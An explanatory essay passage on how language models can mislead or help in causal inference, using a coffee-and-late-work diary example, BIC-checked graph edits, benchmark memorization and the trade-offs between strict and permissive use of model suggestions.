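The estimated effect depends on which graph the model gives the software, as the 100 nights in the woman's diary show. If the model gives it the chain, in which coffee made her work late, the estimated effect is the difference between nights with and without coffee, 68 − 32 = 36 percentage points. If it gives the fork, in which late work made her drink coffee, the software compares nights with and without coffee separately for late and early nights, and returns an effect of zero. Both calculations are correct, but a model that assumes causes too readily will choose the first graph and present its assumption as a measured result.

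### Letting the data overrule the model

Some systems use statistics to check the arrows themselves. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CauScientist*, had a model suggest one change at a time to a causal graph, such as adding or reversing an arrow. A program accepted the change only if it improved the graph's score on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k × ln N

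The first term gets smaller as the graph fits the data better. The second term penalizes complexity, where k is the number of quantities that must be estimated for the graph and N is the number of observations. A lower score is better. The program also kept a list of rejected changes so that the model would not suggest them again.

Suppose a model is given the data on the 100 nights and proposes a direct arrow from coffee to short nights, in addition to the one from late work. The extra arrow adds two quantities to estimate but doesn't improve the fit, because coffee makes no difference once late work is known. The score therefore gets worse by 2 × ln 100 = 9.2, and the program rejects the arrow. This check guards against one kind of causal hallucination even if the model remains just as biased.

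But the two graphs that fit the diary get the same score, because they fit equally well and each needs five quantities. Peng and colleagues' program could often distinguish such graphs because its data, unlike the diary, included experiments in which someone had set each variable in turn.

On a medical graph with 37 variables, Qwen3-32B alone averaged 61.8 errors (missing, extra or reversed arrows), and the combined system averaged 17.8. That is a 71% reduction. The abstract's figure of 44.0% is actually the difference in the number of errors. The combined system could also draw on a graph from AVICI, a purely statistical method, so the checking may not account for all of the improvement.

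Another uncertainty is that the model may have memorized the test graphs. All four graphs in Peng and colleagues' tests come from a long-standing public collection, and *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 could complete standard causal-graph benchmarks almost perfectly after seeing part of them. A model that remembers the right arrows will make better suggestions on those graphs than on a user's own data.

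Researchers disagree about how much influence the model should have over the causal graph. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a system that enforces the model's suggested arrows unless strong statistical evidence contradicts them. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that a model should help prepare the data, explain a method's assumptions and interpret the output, but should never supply an arrow or a causal conclusion. Roy and Parbhoo use a program to choose the graph, but the program still relies on the model's answers about interventions.

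The stricter rule is safer where weak evidence, as in a short diary, could lead to a false arrow being accepted. But it also excludes background knowledge from the model's training, such as the fact that caffeine is a stimulant. Statistics on 100 nights can't reveal that fact, which might be a reasonable basis for choosing between two graphs that fit the data equally well.

Causal claims in news reports usually can't be checked against data. The nearest equivalent is to combine several of the model's answers by a fixed rule. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* splits the question of whether one event caused another into six smaller ones, including whether the first event came earlier, was sufficient for the second and was necessary for it. A formula outside the model then combines the answers. Average precision was 9.3% higher than that of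 the next best method that needed no training, and F1 was 6.2% higher. Together, these gains suggest fewer false positives without a matching loss of real causes. They don't show how much the same model improved over being asked a plain question, because the comparison is with other methods.

### What can an ordinary user apply?

Only developers and people who run open-weight models on their own computers can fine-tune a model on marked news sentences or access its internal features. Anyone, including someone who uses ChatGPT in a browser, can use the reminder prompt that Mai and colleagues imitated, though it may only make the model more cautious.

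A user with data can ask a model that runs code to calculate the answer instead of estimating it from the text. The woman with the diary could ask it to list the causal graphs that fit her records, calculate the effect of coffee under each, and name the assumption on which they differ. She would get 36 points under one graph and zero under the other, and reporting both is more honest than reporting either alone. She should check the graphs herself because she has information that the model lacks, such as whether she usually makes coffee before or after she decides to work late.

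Of these remedies, only the coin-toss experiment with decaffeinated coffee would give her new information. After sixty evenings, she would have about thirty nights with each kind of coffee, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 24 percentage points either way. That is too wide to detect a small effect, but if coffee really added 36 points to her chance of a short night, she would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting it.
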